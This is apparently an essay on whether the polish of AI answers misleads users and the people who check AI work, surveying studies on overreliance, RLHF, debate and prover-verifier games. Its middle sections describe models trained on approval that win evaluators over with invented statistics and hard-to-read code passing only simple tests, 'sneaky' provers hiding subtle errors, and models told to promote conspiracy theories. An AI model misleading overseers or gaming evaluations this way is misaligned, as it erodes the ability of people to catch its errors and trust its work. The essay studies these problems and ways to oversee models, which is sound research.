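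In the ranking task, the researchers had told the chatbot to defend its mistakes with plausible reasons. A few of the people who relied on it most paused for a long time, asked it a question and then accepted its answer.

On the trip-planning task, people who accepted many errors typically pasted whole paragraphs into their answers five or six times a minute without editing them. Those who accepted few errors pasted less often and sometimes revised what they had pasted. Some also spent time reading the task before turning to the chatbot. These are correlations in a small group, and Liu and colleagues set time limits that made people need the chatbot's help. Still, the ready-to-use form of the text may matter, because users can paste a finished paragraph straight into an answer but would have to rework rough notes first.

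### Finished documents and working code

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) is more relevant to the effect of polish. It examined 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. In 12.3% of them, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users gave more direction in these conversations than in the others, for example by explaining their goal (14.7 percentage points more often) or specifying a format (14.5 points). But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points).

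Users scrutinized artifacts less even though they revised them more. They built on Claude's earlier replies 9.7 percentage points more often than in other conversations. Across the whole sample, conversations with such revision were 5.6 times as likely to include questions about Claude's reasoning, so one might have expected more scrutiny of artifacts.

Anthropic suggests that users may see no need to question work that looks finished. It also suggests that facts may matter less in these tasks, as when someone designs a screen layout, or that users may test the work outside the conversation, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Outside testing is quite likely for code, since running a program is a better check than asking the chatbot to justify it. The analysis compares artifacts with ordinary replies, not polished artifacts with rough ones, so the role of polish remains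 a guess.

### Saved effort, low stakes and earned trust

One reason people might accept wrong answers this often, apart from fluency, is that any answer saves them the work of finding their own. In the pooled data from Shaw and Nave, people who enjoy effortful thinking were less affected by whether the chatbot was right, as this explanation would predict. But if saving effort were all that mattered, a bare answer should mislead people as often as one with a full explanation, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, bare hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did. The time limit also gave people a reason to save effort, but they didn't use the chatbot more.

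Low stakes are another possible reason. A wrong answer about a cartoon turtle has no serious consequences, so a sensible person may not bother to resist a suggestion. The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues test this best, because they varied the money at stake without adding feedback. With ten cents at stake on each question, people asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Experiment 3) and got more answers right, but most of the overreliance remained. Ten cents is a weak test of how people behave when they could lose a deposit. Still, stakes can't explain everything, because in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, some people opened web pages for every question and others for none, even though they all faced the same questions.

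Trust may also have been earned, since someone whose assistant has been right for months has reason to expect another right answer. Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI followed wrong answers more often, but participants reported their trust after the puzzles, so their ratings may partly reflect how the session had gone. Earned trust becomes misplaced when people carry it over to questions on which the assistant is much less reliable. For example, a person who has had good answers about film plots may not realise that the assistant is much less reliable about the colour of a uniform.

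Fluency could also play a part alongside these explanations. People can use polished text without editing it, which saves effort. Polish also makes a wrong answer look like the many right ones that earned the user's trust, whereas a clumsily worded error might stand out. Researchers would need to vary fluency along with money and feedback, and record whether people check, to find out how much fluency adds. Park and colleagues did part of this by varying only how confident the wording was.

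## Whether polish is evidence of accuracy

Premise 3 is that polish is a poor guide to the correctness of AI output. Few people would say the same of human writing. A tenant who gets two letters about notice periods, one clear and one muddled, has some reason to believe the clear one, because writing clearly about a contract takes effort and usually some understanding of it.

### The case for trusting what reads easily

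Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, defend treating ease of processing as a sign of truth. They draw on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if the process behind it produces true beliefs often enough. Reber and Unkelbach require only that the process do better than chance, and they argue that relying on ease of processing does so if most of the statements a person has come across are true.

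Their calculation is about statements that repetition has made easy to process, and it assumes that repetition makes false statements as easy as true ones. An easy statement is then as likely to be true as any other statement the person has heard. Suppose 90% of those statements are true and the person believes 60% of them, regardless of which are true. The person judges 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of them correctly, but would get 90% right by believing them all. Like Levine's defence of believing by default, this defence works because most statements are true, and the feeling of ease adds nothing to it.

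Reber and Unkelbach also suggest two reasons why statements that are easy to process might be more likely to be true. The Great Pyramid has one correct height and many incorrect ones, so people should hear the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one, which makes it easier to process. True statements also fit together, and people find related words easier to process than unrelated ones. Neither reason applies when a sentence is easy to process because of its style.

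### Human and machine fluency in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer is right once the reader has noticed that it is fluent:

P(right | fluent) = P(fluent | right) × P(right) / [P(fluent | right) × P(right) + P(fluent | wrong) × P(wrong)]

The bar in P(fluent | wrong) means "given", so the expression is the share of wrong answers that are fluent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of answers are right whether a person or an AI writes them. Human writers are fluent in 80% of their right answers and 30% of their wrong ones, while the AI is fluent in 98% of its right answers and 96% of its wrong ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers from each.

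| | Fluent, right | Fluent, wrong | Clumsy, right | Clumsy, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 560 | 90 | 140 | 210 |
| AI | 686 | 288 | 14 | 12 |

A fluent human answer is right with probability 560 / 650 = 0.86, and a fluent AI answer with probability 686 / 974 = 0.70. Someone who has learned from human writing how much to trust fluent answers, and trusts fluent AI answers equally, is overconfident by 16 percentage points.

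The AI's polish is almost no evidence of accuracy because its wrong answers are almost as polished as its right ones. If it were fluent in 98% of right answers and only 30% of wrong ones, a fluent answer would be right 88% of the time. Dividing the percentage of right answers that are fluent by the percentage of wrong answers that are fluent gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly fluency should change a reader's belief that an answer is right. A ratio of 1 would mean that fluency is no evidence. The ratio is 80 / 30, or about 2.7, for the human writers and 98 / 96, or about 1.02, for the AI.

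Readers also lose clumsy writing as a useful warning of errors. Someone who checked only the 350 clumsy human answers would find 210 of the 300 errors, but someone who checked only the AI's 26 clumsy answers would find 12 of its 300.

### When overconfidence changes a decision

Checking an answer is worthwhile when the check costs less than the expected loss from accepting the answer unchecked. Suppose a wrong answer costs the reader $10 and a check that always finds the error costs $2. If the AI's true error rate is 30%, the expected loss is $3 per answer, so the reader should check. A reader who thinks the error rate is 14% expects to lose only $1.40 and doesn't check. Over 100 answers, that reader saves $200 on checks but loses about $300 to errors.

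The same overconfidence changes the decision only when the check takes between 1.4 and 3 units of effort. Both estimates would justify a check that took 1 unit, and neither would justify one that took 4, so the overconfidence would do no harm in either case. It therefore matters least for checks that take seconds and for those that are hardly ever worth the effort.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

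In *Making Talk Cheap*, the economists Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how much information written job proposals carried before and after language models arrived. They studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a price and a short proposal, and scored each proposal mainly on how closely it was tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67.

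Employers had good reason to value higher-scoring proposals. Workers tended to spend more time on them, and those who spent more time were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, even though over three quarters of the proposals took less than two minutes.

After language models spread and the site introduced its own AI writing tool, a higher score no longer predicted a five-star result. Employers valued a higher score less than before, but still at $14.85, so some were apparently still paying for a signal that no longer predicted the quality of the work. Galdin and Silbert could observe results only for workers who were hired, which may hide part of the connection between scores and results, but the same was true of the earlier period.

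This is good evidence that a signal can lose its value when writing becomes easy, but the signal here was tailoring to the job rather than polish. Even before ChatGPT, employers placed no detectable value on a group of general qualities that included clear English and a professional tone. A worker could paste one polished proposal into every application, whereas a tailored one required reading the job description. An assistant that works the tenant's own circumstances into its answer imitates this stronger signal with almost no effort.

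### Whether readers adjust

The Bayes example assumes that readers keep applying the human rule to AI text. Employers on Freelancer.com partly stopped doing so. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* that the correlation between a tailored cover letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the site launched its tool. The drop appeared within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work. Employers gave more weight to workers' records on the site.

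A chatbot user may find it harder to adjust than an employer would. The average job in these data attracted about 51 applications, so an employer could hardly miss a sudden increase in tailored letters, and hiring the wrong person had consequences. The tenant reads one answer and may not learn for months that it was wrong.

Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether people who learn to distrust one kind of fluency also distrust other kinds. Silva and colleagues trained people to distrust clear print, but those people still believed repeated statements. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, people with similar training distrusted repeated statements too.

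AI assistance can also make writing a better guide to the writer's knowledge. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and evaluators judged their expertise. ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% on average. But when the writers came from non-English-speaking countries, evaluators became more accurate, because ChatGPT improved the experts' pitches more than the non-experts'. Weak English had probably been hiding what these experts knew.

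### Research papers

Scientific writing shows a similar change, though it is less clear what the change means. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review). Among preprints apparently written without AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to be published in a journal or conference, but among those apparently written with AI, they were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

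Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. Yet they measured quality by reviewers' decisions and scores, and reviewers can't have been completely fooled if they rejected these papers more often. The results show that complex writing stopped being a sign of good research, not that it misled experts. Complexity also differs from polish, since long words and sentences usually make a text harder to read. Finally, the results are correlational and depend on software that guesses from a paper's abstract whether its authors used AI.

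*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) is more favourable, finding across 69,209 health informatics articles that AI assistance is not simply a marker of lower quality. The articles came from PubMed, which indexes mostly published research, so reviewers had probably already removed many of the weakest papers. Both results could therefore be correct.

### Confident wording in five languages

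Job applications and papers have human authors, who may know their subject well even if an AI polishes their sentences. For answers a chatbot writes by itself, the closest available test of premise 3 is a study of confident wording. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages. They prompted the models to include phrases such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure" in their answers.

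Across languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 49% for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B. In English, GPT-4o gave about four right answers for every wrong one overall and about eight when it used strong wording, so its strong wording was some evidence of accuracy (a likelihood ratio of nearly 2). The larger Llama model gave about two right answers for every wrong one, however it worded them. Whether strong wording is evidence of accuracy therefore depends on the model.

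Rathi and colleagues then tested how people respond to such phrases. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When the opening was strongly worded, they relied on the answer 65% of the time.

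Rathi and colleagues combined the two results into a measure of overreliance:

overreliance risk = share of strongly worded answers people rely on × share of strongly worded answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o in English, the risk was 66% × 11%, or about 7.5%. The average over English, French, German and Japanese was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and about 40% for Llama-3.1-8B. The risk was highest in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese than in English, but people paid less attention to the hedges and relied on strong wording 79% of the time.

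These percentages are estimates, since nobody in the experiment accepted a wrong answer. Multiplying the two shares assumes that people would rely on right and wrong answers equally often, and that they would treat exam questions as they treated geography trivia. The difference between the models comes entirely from their error rates, because the calculation uses the same reliance figures for both. All three models date from 2024.

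Plain answers are a bigger problem than boastful ones. People relied even more on answers such as "The answer is…" than on strongly worded ones, and models seldom express doubt unless asked to. Readers seem to take a flat statement as a confident one. Training on human approval may make this worse if people prefer answers that sound sure.

### Equally good arguments for both sides

A chatbot's arguments are weak evidence if it can argue just as persuasively for a false claim. Costello and colleagues tested this in four experiments on conspiracy theories. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

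The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the model could raise belief in a theory about as much as it could lower it. In the same fact-check, the standard model's claims averaged 67.5 out of 100 for accuracy when it promoted a theory and 87 when it argued against one. Participants nevertheless rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger, perhaps because they already half believed the theories.

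The instruction to be accurate cut the increase in belief by about three fifths and left the debunking almost as effective as before. It worked partly because the model then failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations, and often argued against it instead. But even in the quarter of the standard model's conversations that had the most accurate claims, promoting a theory raised belief by 11.5 points. A model can mislead with accurate claims by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so a reader who checked every claim might find nothing wrong.

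In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. A persuasive argument's value as evidence therefore depends on the model's safeguards and hidden instructions, which a reader can't judge from the prose.

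In the first experiment, participants' belief in the model's false claims fell by 19 points, to below where it had started, after they learned that the model had misled them and saw it rebut those claims.

These results support premise 3 most strongly for a model instructed to mislead. A model meant to be accurate makes fewer errors and may argue for them less persuasively, although true answers had only a limited advantage in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The results also provide little evidence about polish in particular, because Costello and colleagues didn't vary it.

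### When models are nearly always right

Premise 3 could be true but matter little. If a model is right 98% of the time, its fluent answers are right about 98% of the time too, so a reader who trusts them is well calibrated. The best models of 2026 are that accurate on some very hard tasks.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, solved 49 of them. The physicists at first thought it had got several more wrong, but when they rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded answers to established physics tests also found faulty evaluations, and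 that models scored close to the maximum.

Doubting such a model can lead to underreliance. A physicist who had trusted the original solutions over Astra, for example, would have rejected correct answers. Checking may also waste effort. If the error rate is 2%, a wrong answer causes a loss of 10, and a check takes effort worth 2, the expected loss from accepting an answer unchecked is only 0.2.

This is a good argument for trusting Astra with well-defined physics calculations, but it doesn't help anyone find the remaining errors. In 1,000 answers from a model that is 98% accurate, about 20 are wrong. If those read as smoothly as the rest, a reader has to check nearly all 1,000 to be sure of finding them.

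Overconfidence can still change a decision when the stakes are high. A reader who applied the human likelihood ratio of 2.7 to this model would put the chance of error at about 0.8% instead of 2%. If a mistake costs $1,000 and a check costs $10, the expected loss without the check is $20, so the check is worthwhile, but the reader expects to lose only about $8 and skips it.

The errors that good models still make may also be harder to notice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the problems, and Chandra and colleagues describe its errors as subtle. In one, it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data specified in the question. Weaker agents made some mistakes that would have been obvious to an expert, such as using five-dimensional formulas in a four-dimensional problem. But some of Astra's failures were easy to see. Without web access, it wrongly declared two problems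 impossible, so a user would at least know there was no answer to rely on.

Accuracy also varies far more between models than polish does. With web access, the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 solved 27 and 21 of the same 50 problems. Both can write fluent prose, so someone who judged by style could easily give them the trust that Astra's results justify. The test covered only problems with definite answers that experts could verify, and Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once. Astra's score is weak evidence of how well it would answer a vague question about a contract it hasn't seen.

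Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that greater accuracy can itself do harm, because it creates a false sense of certainty that leads people to trust a system blindly and stop checking it. They call this the accuracy paradox. Their argument is conceptual and they report no measurements, but arithmetic shows when it could hold. If 4% of answers are wrong and people check half of all answers, errors get through in 2% of answers. If the error rate falls to 3% but people check only a tenth, that rises to 2.7%. If the error rate instead falls from 30% to 2%, fewer errors get through even if people go from checking half the answers to checking none.

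## People whose job is to check AI work

If ordinary users check less as models improve, the people whose job is to look for errors have to catch more of them. These people include the raters whose judgements train a model, the programmers who review its code, the doctors who read its diagnoses and the referees who assess papers written with it. They know before reading an output that it may be wrong, so they don't need a trigger to start checking. According to Premise 4, polish still weakens their checking. They may also miss errors for other reasons, such as automation bias.

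### How training on approval rewards convincing answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) partly shapes the manner of many chatbots. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second system that predicts which answers raters will like. They then adjust the chatbot step by step so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

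A common way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which e is about 2.718:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters see two versions of the answer to the tenant, both giving 30 days, and prefer the more confident one 73% of the time. A reward model trained on these ratings learns to score the confident version one point higher, because a one-point gap corresponds to a 73% preference (1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.73). The extra point doesn't depend on whether 30 days is right, and the chatbot can get it on every question by sounding confident.

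The chatbot can also raise its score by being right, as long as raters notice. For example, a rater comparing a right answer with a wrong one might spot the error 60% of the time and otherwise pick the more polished answer. If each answer is equally likely to be the more polished, the rater picks the right one in 60% + 20% = 80% of pairs. If the wrong answer is always more polished, that falls to 60%. In both cases the rater picks the right answer more than half the time, so training should improve accuracy on questions the chatbot can answer. On questions it can't answer, it can raise its score only by making a wrong answer more appealing.

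### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone affects how many factual errors raters find. Five language models summarised news articles, described products and explained how to do things. Hidden instructions either told the models to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", told them to sound cautious and uncertain, or left the tone alone. Online workers marked the answers that contained errors, and Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a sample themselves.

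| Tone of the answers | Workers found a factual error in | The researchers found one in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported the fewest errors in the answers that contained the most errors. They had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but probably seldom did. They earned 60p for checking two answers for several kinds of error and typically made more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

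The tone instruction also changed what the answers said. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, and their errors may have been easier to spot. The researchers' own check covered only about 60 answers in each tone, so their percentages are rough. But Park and colleagues, who kept the errors fixed and changed only a few words, also found that people reported fewer errors in confident text.

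Other workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues rated the overall quality of the answers. Their ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), and factual errors lowered them much less than refusals to answer did. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favour assertive answers. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

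### Evaluators who tried as hard and caught less

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged a model's work before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases.

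Wen and colleagues trained two models on the stories. One learned from users' general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The other learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people usually try only two or three simple cases.

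| Task and reward | Rise in approval of all outputs | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. After the models were trained on judgements of similar arguments, evaluators did worse than chance. The last column compares only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its result isn't due to the trained models failing on different questions.

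The evaluators checked about as much after the model was trained as before, but they caught fewer errors. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times. On the programs, they spent slightly longer with the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. This differs from Premise 4, which predicts that people will check less. A study that recorded only how often overseers check would have missed the drop in errors caught.

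On the stories, the trained models became better at arguing for wrong answers. The original model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up supporting the other, which exposed the error. The trained models kept to a single line of argument and backed it with invented statistics or selected quotations. Evaluators found these more convincing than the evidence the original model made up.

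The trained programming model misled people in almost the opposite way. Its wrong programs were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate parts, so evaluators gave up following the code and relied on their own simple tests. In one example, a tangled program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program was clearer and passed 58.3% of the full set, but failed the evaluator's first test. These results show that training a model with rewards can make its errors harder to catch, but they don't show that polish misleads people.

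### Problems with the training

Later work casts doubt on how far the results for stories apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code that Wen and colleagues had used. During training, the code cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of examples the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and it couldn't learn to be right from such examples. The reward model received only the argument and none of the story, so it had no way to check the answer.

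Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences. They gave both models the full story and used a newer model, Llama 3.1, that reasoned before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas Wen and colleagues had found almost no improvement. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text was the main obstacle.

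According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic part of the design, since human raters often can't check a long source either. That is a fair description of some rating work, but the 2024 paper presented its training as standard and did not mention that information had been cut. The safest conclusion is that training a model on approval from a judge who can't check the facts teaches it to sound right, though this doesn't establish how often developers train models this way.

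The correction doesn't change the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers from the trained models. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three training setups and did not test people, so they can't say whether the errors that remained after proper training were harder to spot. Even if they were, evaluators could still approve fewer errors overall because the model made fewer. If 51 answers in 100 are wrong and evaluators approve 46.7% of those, they approve about 24 wrong answers. If only 28 are wrong and evaluators approve 70.2% of those, they approve about 20. These figures combine two different experiments, so they are only an illustration.

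The programming results may have a similar weakness. About a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit and lost their endings. The model also had little space to write its programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this part.

### Whether expertise protects

Knowledge of a subject should help people catch errors, since they can check an output against what they know. The ten students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues knew Python well, but nine of them made more mistakes after the model was trained than before. They had ten minutes for each program, so they may have lacked time more than knowledge. The study didn't compare them with professional programmers or beginners, so it can't show how much expertise helped.

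Doctors seem able to make good use of a model's reasons. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which physicians diagnosed radiology cases with advice from a language model. Their accuracy improved more when the model set out its reasoning step by step than when it listed alternative diagnoses, apparently because the steps helped them judge whether it was right. Longer explanations did not help people make that judgment in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, but most of those participants knew little about the topics.

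The advantage of step-by-step reasoning was similar for physicians with different levels of experience, and for general and more specialized radiologists. Medical training may therefore be enough to follow the reasoning, and further years of practice may add little. The physicians worked on written cases in controlled conditions, without the interruptions of a hospital. A chain of reasoning also contains different information from a list of diagnoses, so the experiment compared kinds of explanation and did not isolate the effect of polish.

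Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026), in *Eclipsing Expertise*, propose an experiment in which a decision support system makes the same logical error each time and only the fluency of its explanation varies. They have not yet reported results. If experts miss the error more often when the explanation is more fluent, that would be the most direct evidence so far for premise 4.

Referees of scientific papers face the same difficulty, though they have more than minutes to judge the work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on research done largely by AI agents, argues that a rough draft used to show how much effort had gone into a study, and that agents now give hasty work the same clean figures and smooth argument as careful work. The essay doesn't test this with an experiment. The reviewers studied by Kusumegi and colleagues gave lower scores to complex prose when it came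 from AI, so referees may be able to look past the writing, but doing so would take more work on each paper.

### Two models that disagree

An overseer who doesn't know enough to find an error might still recognise it when someone points it out. This is the idea behind debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can only question that model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. In a debate over the tenant's contract, the model arguing for 60 days could quote clause 14.2, which the model arguing for 30 days would have good reason to leave out.

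In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people hard questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The AI models had the text, and a program marked whether their quotations from it were genuine. Each question had one right answer and one plausible wrong one. When a single model advised people, it argued for the wrong answer half the time.

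| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

After a debate, people were also better calibrated and, if anything, too cautious. In one version that Khan and colleagues tested, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. An organisation could accept such verdicts and send the rest to somebody with time to read the source. Letting judges ask the debaters questions did not improve the judges' accuracy.

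Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by having them write up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters led language-model judges to the right answer more often, while a more persuasive single adviser led them to it less often. In a debate, persuasiveness helped the side arguing for the right answer more, probably because that side could find better quotations in the text. A single adviser faced no opponent, and extra persuasiveness helped it most when it was wrong, because the models already argued well for right answers and had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

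*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. All the judges were language models, most of them weaker than the debaters. On every task, judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, it did little or no better after a debate than when it answered alone. Much of the benefit that Khan and colleagues found may therefore have come from quotations that the judges couldn't otherwise have read.

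A single adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is also a weak baseline for debate, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. In another version, they let the adviser choose its own side, as an ordinary assistant does. The judge was just as convinced by the adviser's wrong choices as by its right ones. When one model in a debate chose its side this way, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices than it did with a single adviser, but also slightly more of the right ones.

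In all these debates, one side had to defend the right answer. Two assistants built on the same model might both answer that the notice period is 30 days, and neither would argue for 60 unless assigned to. Khan and colleagues also expect debate to fail without verified evidence, because a model could invent a passage and the judge could not tell.

### Answers that a weaker model can check

Developers can also train a model to write answers whose errors are easy to find. OpenAI researchers tried this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They first rewarded a model only for reaching the right answer. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew long, worked through each problem several times and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution made nearly twice as many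 errors on these solutions as on those from the original model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Rewarding only correct answers can therefore also make errors harder to catch.

The alternative that Kirchner and colleagues tested is a game between a strong model, called the prover, and a much smaller one, called the verifier. It runs in rounds:

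1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover plays two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns one for wrong solutions that do.
3. The sneaky prover's successes go into the verifier's next round of training, so the same trick works less well again.

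A perfect result would be both complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those designed to fool it. Real models only come close to either, so Kirchner and colleagues measured how hard a verifier was to fool. They trained separate provers only to win the verifier's approval, which is a small-scale version of RLHF with a small model in place of the human raters. Against some early verifiers, such a prover learned to win approval while fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. Later verifiers took much longer to fool.

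The sneaky solutions also became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution gave his age as 36, using the obviously false equation 5 × 9 = 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to get Shawna's, but every calculation after that was correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake. People appeared to miss more of the later errors, though that evidence comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

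With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions as accurately as they judged the original model's, and it solved many more problems than that model did. But it gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained on right answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as roughly 60% and 80%. Researchers call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax".

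Kim and Lee tried to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, but during training it is rewarded for being convincing only when that answer is right. On their test, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained with a version of the older method. Kim and Lee say part of that gap may exist because that model had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

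They ran no tests on people, so it is unclear whether the translations help a human overseer. Both methods also need training problems with known answers, which are plentiful in school mathematics but scarce for questions such as whether a contract is fair.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Some mathematical proofs can be checked without trusting the prose that accompanies them. In the programming language Lean, an author states a theorem and writes out its proof, and a small program checks that every step follows from fixed rules. A confident tone or an elegant introduction doesn't affect the result.

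When a paper comes without Lean code, a reader has to check the written argument, where a wrong sign can look as correct as the right one. Lean would reject a step that depended on the wrong sign, because the step wouldn't follow.

Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person must still confirm that the statement matches the prose, which can be difficult. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. An author who forgot this could correctly prove a theorem about differences that isn't the one described in the paper. A reader who relies on the paper's summary to learn what the code proves is again trusting prose, which Lean doesn't check.

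This check still takes far less work than reading the whole argument, because a theorem and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. Overseers also know exactly where to spend their effort. They can't take this shortcut with a tenancy agreement, because before a program could prove that 30 days is enough, somebody would have to answer the tenant's question by writing down precisely what the contract requires.

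## Designing explanations and interfaces that lead people to check

When no program can prove that 30 days' notice is enough, a person has to check. Designers can encourage checking by giving people a reason to doubt the answer, making it quicker to check, having people think before they see it, showing them how often the system fails, or making the output less polished. All of these measures have drawbacks, and some reduce overreliance only by making people reject more answers, both right and wrong.

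### Rejecting wrong answers or rejecting everything

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and users accept 90% of each kind, or 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The developer then adds a delay and a confirmation box to every answer, and acceptance of each kind drops to 60%, or 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones.

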